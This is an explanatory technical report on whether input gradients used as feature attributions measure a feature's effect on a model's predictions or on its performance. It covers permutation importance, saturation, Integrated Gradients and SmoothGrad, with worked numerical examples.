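# Input gradients as feature attributions: do they measure a feature's effect on predictions, its effect on performance, or both?

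## What are input gradients, and what do "effect" and "performance" mean?

An input gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each feature of a machine-learning model's input. A feature is one coordinate of the input, such as a pixel, a column in a table, or one entry in the list of numbers that represents a word. Each derivative is the rate at which the model's output changes as that feature changes. Researchers use input gradients to explain predictions. For example, if a slight change to one pixel would greatly raise an image classifier's score for "greyhound", the pixel counts as important to that score. Feature attribution methods score each feature's importance to the model's output, and the input gradient is the simplest of them.

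An "important" feature can mean one that changes a model's predictions or one that makes them more accurate, and a feature can change predictions a lot without making them more accurate. Whether input gradients measure a feature's effect on predictions, its effect on performance, or both depends on which quantity one differentiates and how one checks the result.

### The model, its outputs and its loss

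A trained model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₚ) with p features and returns a prediction f(x). A model of house prices returns one number, while a classifier returns a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each probability depends on all the logits, so a change in the input can lower the probability of "greyhound" just by raising the logit for "whippet".

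A loss measures how wrong a prediction is, given the true answer, called the label. For prices, the loss is usually the squared error, (y − f(x))², where y is the actual sale price. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. Computing a logit or a probability requires only the model and an input, but computing a loss also requires the label.

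### From a derivative to a ranking

Suppose a model predicts a house's price, in thousands of dollars, from its area a in square metres and its age g in years:

f(a, g) = 3a − 0.01ag

For a 20-year-old house of 100 square metres, it predicts 280. The partial derivative with respect to area is the rate at which the prediction changes when area changes and age stays fixed. It equals 3 − 0.01g, which is 2.8 for this house, so one more square metre raises the prediction by about $2,800. The partial derivative with respect to age is −0.01a, or −1, so one more year lowers the prediction by about $1,000. Together they form the input gradient, (2.8, −1). The gradient depends on the input, so for a 50-year-old house of the same size the first entry would be 2.5.

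A neural network is a long chain of simple steps, each with a known derivative, and the chain rule of calculus combines those derivatives by multiplying them. The computer first runs the input through the network (the forward pass) and keeps the intermediate values. It then works back from the output to the input, multiplying the derivative it has so far by the derivative of each step. All the features feed into the same later layers, so the computer does the work for those layers only once, and a single backward pass gives the derivatives for every feature. Nudging each feature in turn would take an extra forward pass per feature, or about 150,000 passes for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Training uses the same backward procedure to find the derivatives with respect to the model's internal weights.

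Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* works through one such step in its chapter *Saliency Maps*. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. When the gradient is passed back through the network, a ReLU lets it through only where the number was positive. In Molnar's example, four units receive the values 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the gradients arriving from the next layer are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, so only the 0.4 is passed back and the rest become zero. If every route from a feature to the output runs through a unit that blocks the gradient, the feature gets a score of zero, even if a larger change to it would change the output. This is one form of saturation.

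The chapter's recipe for images, which it credits to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman in 2014, is to run the forward pass, differentiate the score of the chosen class with respect to the pixels, and display the result as a picture, a saliency map. The general version works on any differentiable model:

1. Choose a single number to explain, such as a price, a logit, a probability or a loss.
2. Differentiate it with respect to the input.
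3. Take absolute values, to see how strongly the number responds to each feature, or keep the signs, to see in which direction.
4. Rank the features.

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a software library for attribution methods, explains the third step. Close to the input, a smooth model is approximately linear, and the entries of the gradient are the coefficients of that linear approximation. Their absolute values can then serve as importance scores, much as analysts use the coefficients of an ordinary regression. Like regression coefficients, these scores depend on the units of the features. In the two-feature example, area outranks age, 2.8 to 1, but if the table recorded area in square feet, its derivative would be about 0.26 and age would rank first.

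The gradient of the loss and the gradient of the class score are easy to confuse, but they can rank features differently. Molnar's text describes the method as taking the gradient of the loss function for the class of interest, but the formula below it differentiates the class score and contains no label.

These methods are local, meaning that they give a score for one input, while a global method gives a score for a whole dataset. Averaging the absolute gradients over many houses gives a global score. Averaging the signed gradients does too, but a feature that raises some prices and lowers others may then have a score near zero.

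### A column of random numbers

Now take a house-price model with three columns: area, age, and a column of random numbers that somebody left in the table by mistake. To take units out of the picture, rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that the columns are unrelated to one another. Actual prices, in thousands of dollars, follow 300 + 60 × area − 20 × age, plus some unpredictable variation. The model had too few sales to learn from, found a chance pattern in the random column, and ended up with

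f = 300 + 60 × area − 20 × age + 40 × random

The gradient of the predicted price is 60, −20 and 40 for every house. By absolute value, the random column ranks second, ahead of age. This ranking correctly describes the model, which adds $40,000 to a house's predicted price for each unit of the random number, but it doesn't show which columns help to predict prices.

An *effect-based* measure captures how much a feature changes the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. A *performance-based* measure captures how much a feature changes the model's loss or accuracy, judged against true labels. The random column has a large effect, but it worsens performance on new houses. Holding it at its average of 0 would lower the mean squared error on those houses by 1,600, the square of 40.

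### Permutation importance

The standard performance-based measure is permutation importance. The analyst computes the model's average loss on a dataset, shuffles one feature's values among the rows, and computes the loss again. The increase in loss is the feature's importance. Shuffling preserves the feature's distribution but breaks its link with the target and with the other features. Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, in *Model Interpretation*, trace the method to Breiman, who introduced it in 2001 for random forests (models that average many decision trees), and to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who extended it to any model in 2019. Because the result varies from one shuffle to another, analysts average over several shuffles.

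Shuffling can serve the other purpose just as well. Captum's version records the change in the output or the change in the loss, as the user prefers. For the three-column model, with normally distributed columns, the results on new houses can be worked out exactly:

| Column | Gradient of predicted price | Average change in prediction after shuffling ($ thousands) | Rise in mean squared error after shuffling |
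|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 60 | 68 | 7,200 |
| Age | −20 | 23 | 800 |
| Random numbers | 40 | 45 | 0 |

The first two columns of figures give the same ranking, and the third gives a different one. So whether a measure is effect-based or performance-based depends on the quantity it records, not on how it disturbs the input.

The random column in the last row has a permutation importance of zero, even though it adds 1,600 to the model's squared error, because shuffling replaces one set of irrelevant numbers with another that does just as much damage. Replacing the column's values with their average instead gives an importance of −1,600, because this removes the added error. Both comparisons are based on performance, but the column looks harmless in the first and harmful in the second.

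A feature's measured effect on performance also depends on whether it is measured on training data or unseen data. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a worked example from a software library, adds two random columns to the passenger list of the Titanic and trains a random forest to predict who survived. The forest reaches 100% accuracy on its training data and 81.4% on passengers it has not seen. Its built-in importance score, which measures how well the splits on each column separate the classes during training, ranks one of the random columns among the most important features. On the unseen passengers, permutation importance puts both random columns close to zero, with sex and ticket class at the top. On the training data, it ranks the random columns considerably higher, because the forest had used them to memorise individual passengers. Limiting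 how finely the trees could split lowered training accuracy to 81.0%, raised accuracy on unseen passengers to 83.2%, and reduced the importance of the random columns on both sets.

The forest's built-in score is not a clean example of an effect-based measure, since it uses the labels of the training data. But the Titanic example does show that "performance" has to mean performance on particular data. Dandl and colleagues therefore advise computing performance-based measures on a separate test set, and note that the choice of data matters less for methods that use only predictions. In their example, a credit-risk model trained on German loan records, shuffling the column for the status of the applicant's checking account multiplies the classification error by about 1.18. To show an effect, they plot the average predicted chance of good credit against the size of the loan. It declines slowly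 up to about 10,000 and then levels off. A lender can see from that curve how the model treats large loans, but not whether that treatment is right.

Permutation importance can be misleading when features are correlated. Shuffling the number of bedrooms without changing the area produces nine-bedroom flats of 30 square metres, and the model's errors on such homes are a poor guide to its errors on real ones. SLDS LMU, a statistics group at LMU Munich, raises this problem in its lecture slides. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) reports the criticism that such shuffling overstates the importance of correlated variables, and describes an alternative that draws the new values from the feature's distribution given the other features. This avoids the impossible flats, but the score then measures what the feature adds beyond the information in the other features.

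### Other names for the distinction

"Effect-based" and "performance-based" are descriptive labels here, not settled terms. Searches of the web and preprints found no source that uses this exact pair. Dandl and colleagues come closest, with "performance-based" and "prediction-based" methods, and *Relative Feature Importance* also refers to performance-based methods. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) divides global explanations into explanations of sensitivity and explanations of performance.

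The terms "feature effects" and "feature importance" are more common. Another set of slides from SLDS LMU separates them the way this report separates effect and performance. Effects relate features to the prediction and ignore the true target, while importance concerns prediction performance. The slides add that other authors use "importance" differently, and Molnar is one of them. In *Methods Overview*, he describes feature effects as the relationship between inputs and outputs, and feature importance as a ranking of the features, where the definition of importance depends on the method. His list of importance methods includes permutation importance, but also a ranking built from SHAP, a method that divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. In its usual form SHAP doesn't use labels, so by the slides' definitions that ranking is based on effects,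 even though Molnar lists it under importance.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts methods by the quantity they explain. SHAP explains the prediction for one input, LossSHAP explains the loss on one input, and permutation tests explain the loss over a dataset. Whether a method is local or global is therefore a separate choice from whether it measures effect or performance. For example, a feature's score for a single house can explain either the predicted price or the error in that price.

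Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Predictive Accuracy*, distinguishes prediction explanation from model-fit attribution, and both from model exploration, which examines how performance changes when one adds or removes features. In his medical example, a test may influence many diagnoses while adding little to their accuracy, or even reducing it. He classifies Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, as prediction explanation.

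*Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (Parr, Wilson and Hamrick, 2020) makes a similar-looking but different distinction, between a feature's "importance" for prediction and its "impact". Impact there means the feature's effect on the real-world response, such as a patient's recovery, and it is estimated from the data without a model's predictions. The random column has no impact in this sense, because random numbers don't change what anyone pays for a house, though it still has a large effect on the model.

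Some applied researchers report both kinds. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses permutation importance, with 30 shuffles of each feature on validation data, to measure the feature's effect on predictive performance, and SHAP values to measure the size and direction of its influence on the prediction.

With input gradients, the choice between effect and performance first arises when deciding what to differentiate. The derivative of the predicted price describes how a column changes that price, while the derivative of the squared error describes how the column changes the error and requires the actual sale price. The choice arises again when testing the scores. An evaluator can alter the top-ranked columns and measure how far the trained model's predictions move, or run a retraining test, which deletes those columns from the data,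 trains a new model and measures its accuracy. The gradient of the predicted price ranks the random column above age. Altering the columns confirms that order, but retraining reverses it, because a new model is just as accurate without the random numbers and less accurate without age.

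## What does the gradient at a single input measure, and what does it miss?

The house-price model with the random column was linear, so its gradient was the same for every house and could be used to calculate exactly how the predicted price would change if a column changed by any amount. Neural networks are not linear, so their gradients differ from one input to the next, and the gradient at one input is reliable only for small changes to that input.

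### The first-order approximation

Write x for the input, e for a small change to it (one entry per feature) and ∇f(x) for the gradient at x. Then

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · e

The dot means multiplying each derivative by the change in its feature and adding the results. The earlier two-feature model, f(a, g) = 3a − 0.01ag, predicts 280 for a 20-year-old house of 100 square metres, and its gradient there is (2.8, −1). For a house one square metre larger and one year older, the approximation gives 280 + 2.8 − 1 = 281.8, and the model gives 281.79. For a house 50 square metres larger and 30 years older, the approximation gives 390, and the model gives 375. The difference of 15 comes from the term that multiplies area by age, because changing either feature also changes the derivative with respect to the other.

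Among all very small steps of the same length from an input, a step along the gradient raises the prediction most, a step in the opposite direction lowers it most, and a step at right angles to the gradient has almost no effect. We can't tell from the gradient what the model would predict if a feature were missing or had a very different value.

Whether two steps have "the same length" also depends on the units. As the switch to square feet showed, each derivative depends on its feature's units, so the direction of fastest change does too. Suppose a table records a house's distance from the nearest station in centimetres instead of metres. The gradient's entry for distance is then 100 times smaller, and it now counts centimetres, so a step along the gradient contains 10,000 times less movement towards the station than before, relative to the other features. Dividing each column by its standard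 deviation, as in the three-column model, is a sensible convention, but other scalings are possible, and the standard deviations depend on which houses are in the dataset.

### From class probabilities to pixels

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) used gradients to explain single predictions at a time when most methods ranked features for a whole dataset. For a model with two classes, their explanation is the gradient of the probability of the positive class. Each entry's sign shows whether slightly raising the feature would raise or lower that probability, and its size shows how strongly. For classifiers that return only a label, which has no useful derivative, they fitted a smoother classifier to imitate the original and used its gradient instead.

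Their largest test used a model trained to predict, from counts of 142 molecular substructures, whether a compound causes mutations. They standardised the counts and computed the gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten that chemists already knew to cause mutations came close to the top. The five known to counteract mutations ranked 138th of 142 on average. The averages hid an exception that the gradients for individual compounds showed. Epoxides, a harmful group, had gradients just below zero in steroids but positive gradients in almost all other compounds, and chemists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids cause mutations.

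The agreement with chemistry is evidence for the quality of the model as much as for the method, since the gradient of a badly trained model would not have been a reliable guide to chemistry. Baehrens and colleagues state that their notion of explanation, which is effect-based in this report's terms, is unrelated to prediction error and applies to wrong predictions as well as right ones.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to large image classifiers, using the saliency map recipe given earlier. They differentiated the class score (the logit), whereas Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated the probability. When describing a companion technique that generates a typical image of a class, they explained that they used the score because a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes.

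"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested whether its gradient maps fell on the right objects by using them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning system, which had been trained to locate objects. This was a good result for a network trained only on image-level labels. But it is evidence only that the maps point roughly to the object, and a network might depend on something else in the picture.

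### One score per pixel or word

A colour pixel is three features, its red, green and blue values, so it has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three absolute values as the pixel's score. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) added the absolute values instead. The choice can change the ranking. If one pixel has derivatives of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 and another has 0.25 for all three, the first ranks higher by the maximum (0.3 to 0.25) and the second by the sum (0.75 to 0.6).

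The reduction is more drastic with text, because a language model receives each word as an embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers, and the gradient has an entry for each number. One way to get a single score per word is to take the length of the word's gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Another is to multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and add up the products. A word with the embedding (0.5, −1) and the gradient (2, 1) scores about 2.24 by the first method but 0 by the second, because the products are 1 and −1. The two methods can therefore disagree about whether a word is important.

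The gradient's length measures how strongly the prediction responds when the embedding moves in the most effective direction, while the sum of products estimates how much the embedding's current value contributes to the prediction. Small changes are also an awkward fit for words, because a tiny step away from the embedding of "good" usually doesn't reach the embedding of another word.

### Sensitivity and contribution

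The same two quantities come apart in ordinary models. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from the amounts in two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more capital in the second investment than in the first. But if the investor has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the ranking reverses, because the first contributes $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second contributes $10,000.

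The derivative measures *sensitivity*, how fast the output changes as the feature changes, while the dollar amounts measure *contribution*, the part of the output that the feature's current value accounts for. In a linear model the derivative is the weight, so the second investment gets a gradient of 10 whether it holds a million dollars or nothing. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution, which is a little confusing because both explain a single prediction.

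### Saturation

In a linear model one can at least get from sensitivity to contribution by multiplying the weight by the value. When the model curves, that can fail badly. Take a model with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

The function f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. At x = 1 the prediction is about 0.993, all of it due to x, since f(0) = 0. The derivative, 5 exp(−5x), falls from 5 at x = 0 to about 0.034 at x = 1. This correctly describes the effect of small changes, since raising x from 1 to 1.01 adds only about 0.0003 to the prediction. But it understates how much the prediction depends on x being 1 rather than 0 by a factor of almost 30.

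With two features, removing one at a time can also fail to reveal their effect because of saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, gives an example of a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs and stays flat once that sum passes 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is (0, 0). Setting either input to 0 also leaves the output unchanged, because the other input is enough to keep the sum at 1. Either test would suggest that neither input matters, but setting both to 0 drops the output to 0.

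Real networks saturate too. In the 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues gradually brightened 30 random photographs from black to their normal brightness while recording an image classifier's output for the top class. The output leveled off for every photograph, and for most of them at around a fifth of normal brightness. The logits leveled off as well, so the softmax function's upper limit of 1 cannot alone explain the effect.

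In one photograph, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those regions raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. Blacking out parts of a picture can confuse a classifier, but one would expect confusion to lower the probability, so this is fairly good evidence that the network did not need those regions. The evidence comes from one photograph and a network from the mid-2010s, though gradients reportedly often missed the relevant pixels in other images too.

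A gradient can also be zero at a peak. Baehrens and colleagues describe a class whose examples form a cluster between two clusters of another class. The probability of the first class is highest at the centre of its cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though moving far enough left or right would change the label. They suggest looking at second derivatives there, which show that the horizontal axis matters but not which direction to move along it. Where the function is completely flat, second derivatives don't help either.

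### Gradient × input

The simplest repair is to multiply each derivative by the feature's value:

score for feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the gradient multiplied by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In the investment example, this product gives $105,000 and $10,000, the correct contributions. It also doesn't depend on units, because switching from metres to centimetres makes the derivative 100 times smaller and the value 100 times larger.

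Multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly compares the input with a baseline, or reference input, of zero. Zero is sometimes a poor choice, because a feature whose value is zero gets a score of zero however the model uses it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The meaning of zero can also depend on the scale. At the freezing point of water, a temperature feature gets a score of zero in Celsius but can get a nonzero score in Fahrenheit.

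Gradient × input doesn't fix the saturation problem, because it still uses only the slope at the input. In the one-feature example, it gives 1 × 0.034 = 0.034 at x = 1, the same as the gradient. It estimates that setting x to zero would lower the prediction by 0.034, but the actual drop is 0.993.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline to the input. Write x′ for the baseline. The score for feature i is

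IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the factor in front is how far the feature moves. In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the average of 5 exp(−5α) between 0 and 1 is 1 − exp(−5), or about 0.993, which is the whole rise in the prediction.

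The result is exact because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. With several features, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), and they advise checking this each time. In the one-feature example, their formula gives 0.874 with 20 points and 0.969 with 100, so 20 would be too few.

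| Model and input | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−5x) at 1 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.993 |
| The smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂, at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ at (100,000, 1,000) | (1.05, 10) | (105,000, 10,000) | (105,000, 10,000) |

The user now has to choose the baseline, and the scores can depend heavily on it. For the 20-year-old house of 100 square metres, a baseline of zero area and zero age gives 290 for area and −10 for age, which add up to the prediction of 280. If the baseline is instead a 40-year-old house of 80 square metres, for which the model predicts 208, area gets 54 and age gets 18, which add up to the difference of 72 between the two predictions. Both scores for age are correct, and they differ in sign because the house is older than the first baseline and younger than the second.

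Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that contains no signal and for which the prediction is near zero. They recommend a black picture for images and an embedding of all zeros for text. No word has that embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit as importance decreases.

The path is also a choice. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the straight line from zero gives each feature 0.5. Raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ nothing and x₂ the full 1, because changing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. Both splits add up to the correct total of 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknown scores as features but only one prediction to divide, so infinitely many divisions are possible. Extra requirements, or axioms, are needed to narrow them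 down.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They provide four other sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods, but this doesn't establish that the axioms are desirable. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients from zero gives all the credit to the first input, while averaging over the orders in which the inputs could be raised one at a time gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these "somewhat subjective".

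### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of plain gradients tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered across the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the derivative fluctuates with tiny changes in the input. For example, the prediction f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) always stays within 0.01 of x, but its derivative swings between −9 and 11. Smilkov and colleagues found similar fluctuations in an image classifier, where the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably between a photograph and a copy that looked identical to a human.

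Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ

For the wiggly function, the average gradient settles near 1, the slope of the function's overall trend. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, but over a neighbourhood instead of at a point.

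The size of that neighbourhood is a new choice. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye because there was no known right answer to compare them with, and a clearer map isn't necessarily more accurate. Another problem, raised in *AdaptGrad* (2024), is that some of the noisy copies fall outside the range of valid inputs. For example, half of the noisy values for a completely black pixel are below the minimum valid value.

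SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation. In the one-feature example, noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2 raises the score only from 0.034 to between 0.038 and 0.056. Much larger noise would reach the steep part of the curve, but the score would then reflect the model's behaviour at inputs very different from the one being explained.

All three repairs add an assumption that the plain gradient does not need. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They want authors to report the baseline, path or noise along with the scores. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

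### When both answers are right

The gradient can also be a better tool than Integrated Gradients, as in a toy example from *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026). The model is f = x₁ − x₂, and its prediction at the input (1, −1) is 2. The gradient there is (1, −1). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives scores of (1, 1), because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1. If those scores are read as a direction, following it adds the same amount to both features and leaves the prediction at 2.

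The contributions (1, 1) correctly describe where the prediction came from. The first feature added 1 by being 1 instead of 0, and the second added 1 by being −1 instead of 0. The gradient shows how to increase the prediction: raise the first feature and lower the second. A homeowner needs the contributions to understand why the model values her house so highly, but she needs the gradient to decide what to renovate. Using the contributions for that decision could waste her money.

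Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that a single list of feature scores cannot, in general, have two desirable properties for networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. The first is that the scores stay the same within a piece, because the model responds to changes in the same way throughout it. The second is that the scores and the input together are enough to recover the prediction. The two properties conflict even in a linear model, which has one weight per feature plus a constant, because a list with one score per feature has no room for the constant.

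Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the clash with a model that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At (4, 4) and at (1.5, 1.5), the model is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Integrated Gradients from zero gives (10, 6) at the first point but (2.5, 3.5) at the second, because two thirds of the path to the second point lies in the region where x₂ has the larger weight. The scores at (1.5, 1.5) correctly describe how the prediction built up from zero, but they are misleading about how it would change if the features changed further. Srinivas and Fleuret propose scoring the constants inside the network as well as the features.

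### A simulation with known contributions

Nobody knows the true contributions of features in real data, so *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) uses simulated data. The outcome in each dataset is the sum of a separate effect for each of 12 features, plus noise, so each feature's contribution in each row is known. Koenen and Wright trained neural networks on the data, applied the attribution methods to 1,000 test rows, and measured how well each feature's scores correlated with its true contributions. They repeated each setting 200 times.

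For the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the correlations scattered around zero for continuous features and were negative for some categorical ones. Gradient × input did well when the effects were linear and worse when they were not. Integrated Gradients did well throughout, provided the baseline was the average of each feature, and so did methods that average over many baselines.

The gradient fails here almost by definition. If a feature's effect is linear, its true contribution changes with its value while the derivative stays constant, and a constant can't correlate with anything. The gradient did much better in the simulation's second test. Koenen and Wright generated 20 features, only 10 of which influenced the outcome, and checked whether those 10 had the largest absolute scores in each row. For linear effects, the plain gradient separated the two groups almost perfectly, even for networks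 trained on little data. Integrated Gradients with an average baseline was noticeably weaker, because a feature that is at its average in some row contributes nothing relative to that baseline, however much it affects predictions in other rows. For non-linear effects and large samples, the methods with many baselines did better than the gradient.

They conclude that much of the disagreement between methods comes from their different baselines, and that plain gradients are unsuitable for dividing a prediction among features but good for identifying which features matter. But the simulation tested only the easiest case, in which features were uncorrelated and did not interact. It also judged the methods against the process that generated the data, not against what the trained networks had learned. If a network had picked up a chance pattern in one of the ten irrelevant features, as the house-price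 model did with its random column, the gradient would correctly be large, and the test would count that as a mistake.

### Separate scores for El Niño forecasts

Hui and colleagues measure sensitivity and attribution separately in neural networks that forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They trained the networks on 12,000 years of output from a simplified climate model. The networks take 2,162 input features, mostly sea temperatures, currents and the depth of the warm upper layer at points on a grid, and predict the temperature anomaly in the eastern Pacific some months later.

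They treat every explanation as a direction in the space of inputs, and rescale it to a vector e of length 1. The sensitivity score is the slope of the prediction along e, divided by the steepest slope available:

|∇f(x) · e| / ‖∇f(x)‖

The gradient scores 1 by definition. The attribution score is based on the difference between the input and the average state. Only the part of that difference that lies along e is kept and added to the average state. The score is 1 if this reproduces the full change in the prediction, and lower if it produces too little or too much. This test is stricter than completeness and different in kind. In the toy model, the scores (1, 1) add up to the prediction, as completeness requires, but the input (1, −1) has no component along (1, 1), so the attribution score is 0.

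Their own method starts from gradients at all the training inputs. Averaging the gradients directly would let positive and negative ones cancel, so they average outer products instead. The outer product of a gradient with itself is a square table that contains the product of every pair of its entries:

M = average over training inputs z of ∇f(z)∇f(z)ᵀ

The diagonal of M holds each feature's average squared derivative, so positive and negative derivatives can't cancel. The other entries show which features' derivatives rise and fall together. The explanation for an input x is the direction of M^½(x − μ), where μ is the average state and M^½ is the matrix that gives M when multiplied by itself. If the off-diagonal entries are zero, each feature's score is its distance from the average times its typical derivative. In the toy model, the method returns (1, −1), the direction that changes the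 prediction.

The table below gives the scores for a ten-month-ahead forecast of one extreme El Niño, 4.45°C above normal. Each cell lists a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer, in that order.

| Explanation | Sensitivity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.87, 0.20, 0.037 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16, 0.27, 0.41 | 0.14, 0.035, 0.67 |
| Average gradient outer product | 0.61, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.90, 0.83, 0.95 |

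The gradient's attribution score varies enormously between networks with similarly accurate forecasts. The gradient gives the best direction for a tiny step, but that direction may or may not account for the large difference between an ordinary ocean and one about to produce an extreme event. Hui and colleagues designed their method around the qualities they then scored, so its high scores are not very surprising, and the table covers only one event.

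A more independent test used the climate model itself. Starting from ten ordinary states of the simulated ocean, the researchers nudged the model in the direction their method gave for three months, then let it run freely for ten months. Nine of the ten runs ended between 4.33°C and 4.59°C, close to the extreme event, and the tenth reached 3.16°C. Nudges along the plain gradient also moved the temperature the intended way in every completed run. Nudges along Integrated Gradients were less consistent, as one would expect, since that method explains a prediction rather than showing how to change it.

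Neither score in the table depends on the temperature that actually followed, so a wrong forecast could get the same scores as a right one. Taking that temperature into account requires differentiating the loss instead.

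## Is the gradient of the loss different from the gradient of the prediction?

For a model with a single output, such as a temperature or a price, differentiating the loss instead of the prediction changes the size of the scores and sometimes their signs, but it can't reverse the order of any two features. The order can reverse when the model predicts several classes.

### The chain rule for one output

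Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss at an input x whose true answer is y. The true answer stays fixed while the features change, so a feature can affect the loss only by changing the prediction. The chain rule then gives

∂ℓ/∂xᵢ = ℓ′(f(x), y) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where ℓ′ is the rate at which the loss changes as the prediction changes. It is the same number for every feature.

With squared error, ℓ′ is 2(f(x) − y), or twice the model's error. The two-feature house-price model predicts 280 for a 20-year-old house of 100 square metres, and its gradient there is (2.8, −1). If the house sold for 300, ℓ′ is −40 and the loss gradient is (−112, 40). The prediction was too low, so a slightly larger area would reduce the error. If the house sold for 270, ℓ′ is 20 and the loss gradient is (56, −20), so a slightly larger area would increase the error. In all three gradients, the area component is 2.8 times as large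 as the age component, ignoring sign.

In this narrow sense, one gradient is both effect-based and performance-based, because for small changes to this input, the feature with the largest effect on the prediction also has the largest effect on the loss. This agreement does not show that the feature helps the model predict correctly. The true answer affects the loss gradient only through a factor shared by all features, so it cannot reverse their ranking. In the model with the column of random numbers, that column is useless for predicting prices, but it outranks age under both gradients for every house the model misprices.

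### A classifier with two classes

A classifier has more than one output that can be differentiated, such as the logit and the probability. For example, suppose a model computes the logit z = 2x₁ − x₂ and converts it to a probability for class 1, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At the input (1, 1), the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.731.

- The gradient of the logit is (2, −1).
- The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times that, or about (0.39, −0.20).
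- The gradient of the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class) is (p − y) times the logit gradient. That is about (−0.54, 0.27) if the label y is 1, and (1.46, −0.73) if it is 0.

All four vectors lie along the same line, and in each the x₁ component is twice the size of the next largest. The loss gradient is larger when the label is 0 because the model then gives the wrong class the higher probability.

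The multiplying factor varies a lot from one input to another, as the table shows for this kind of model.

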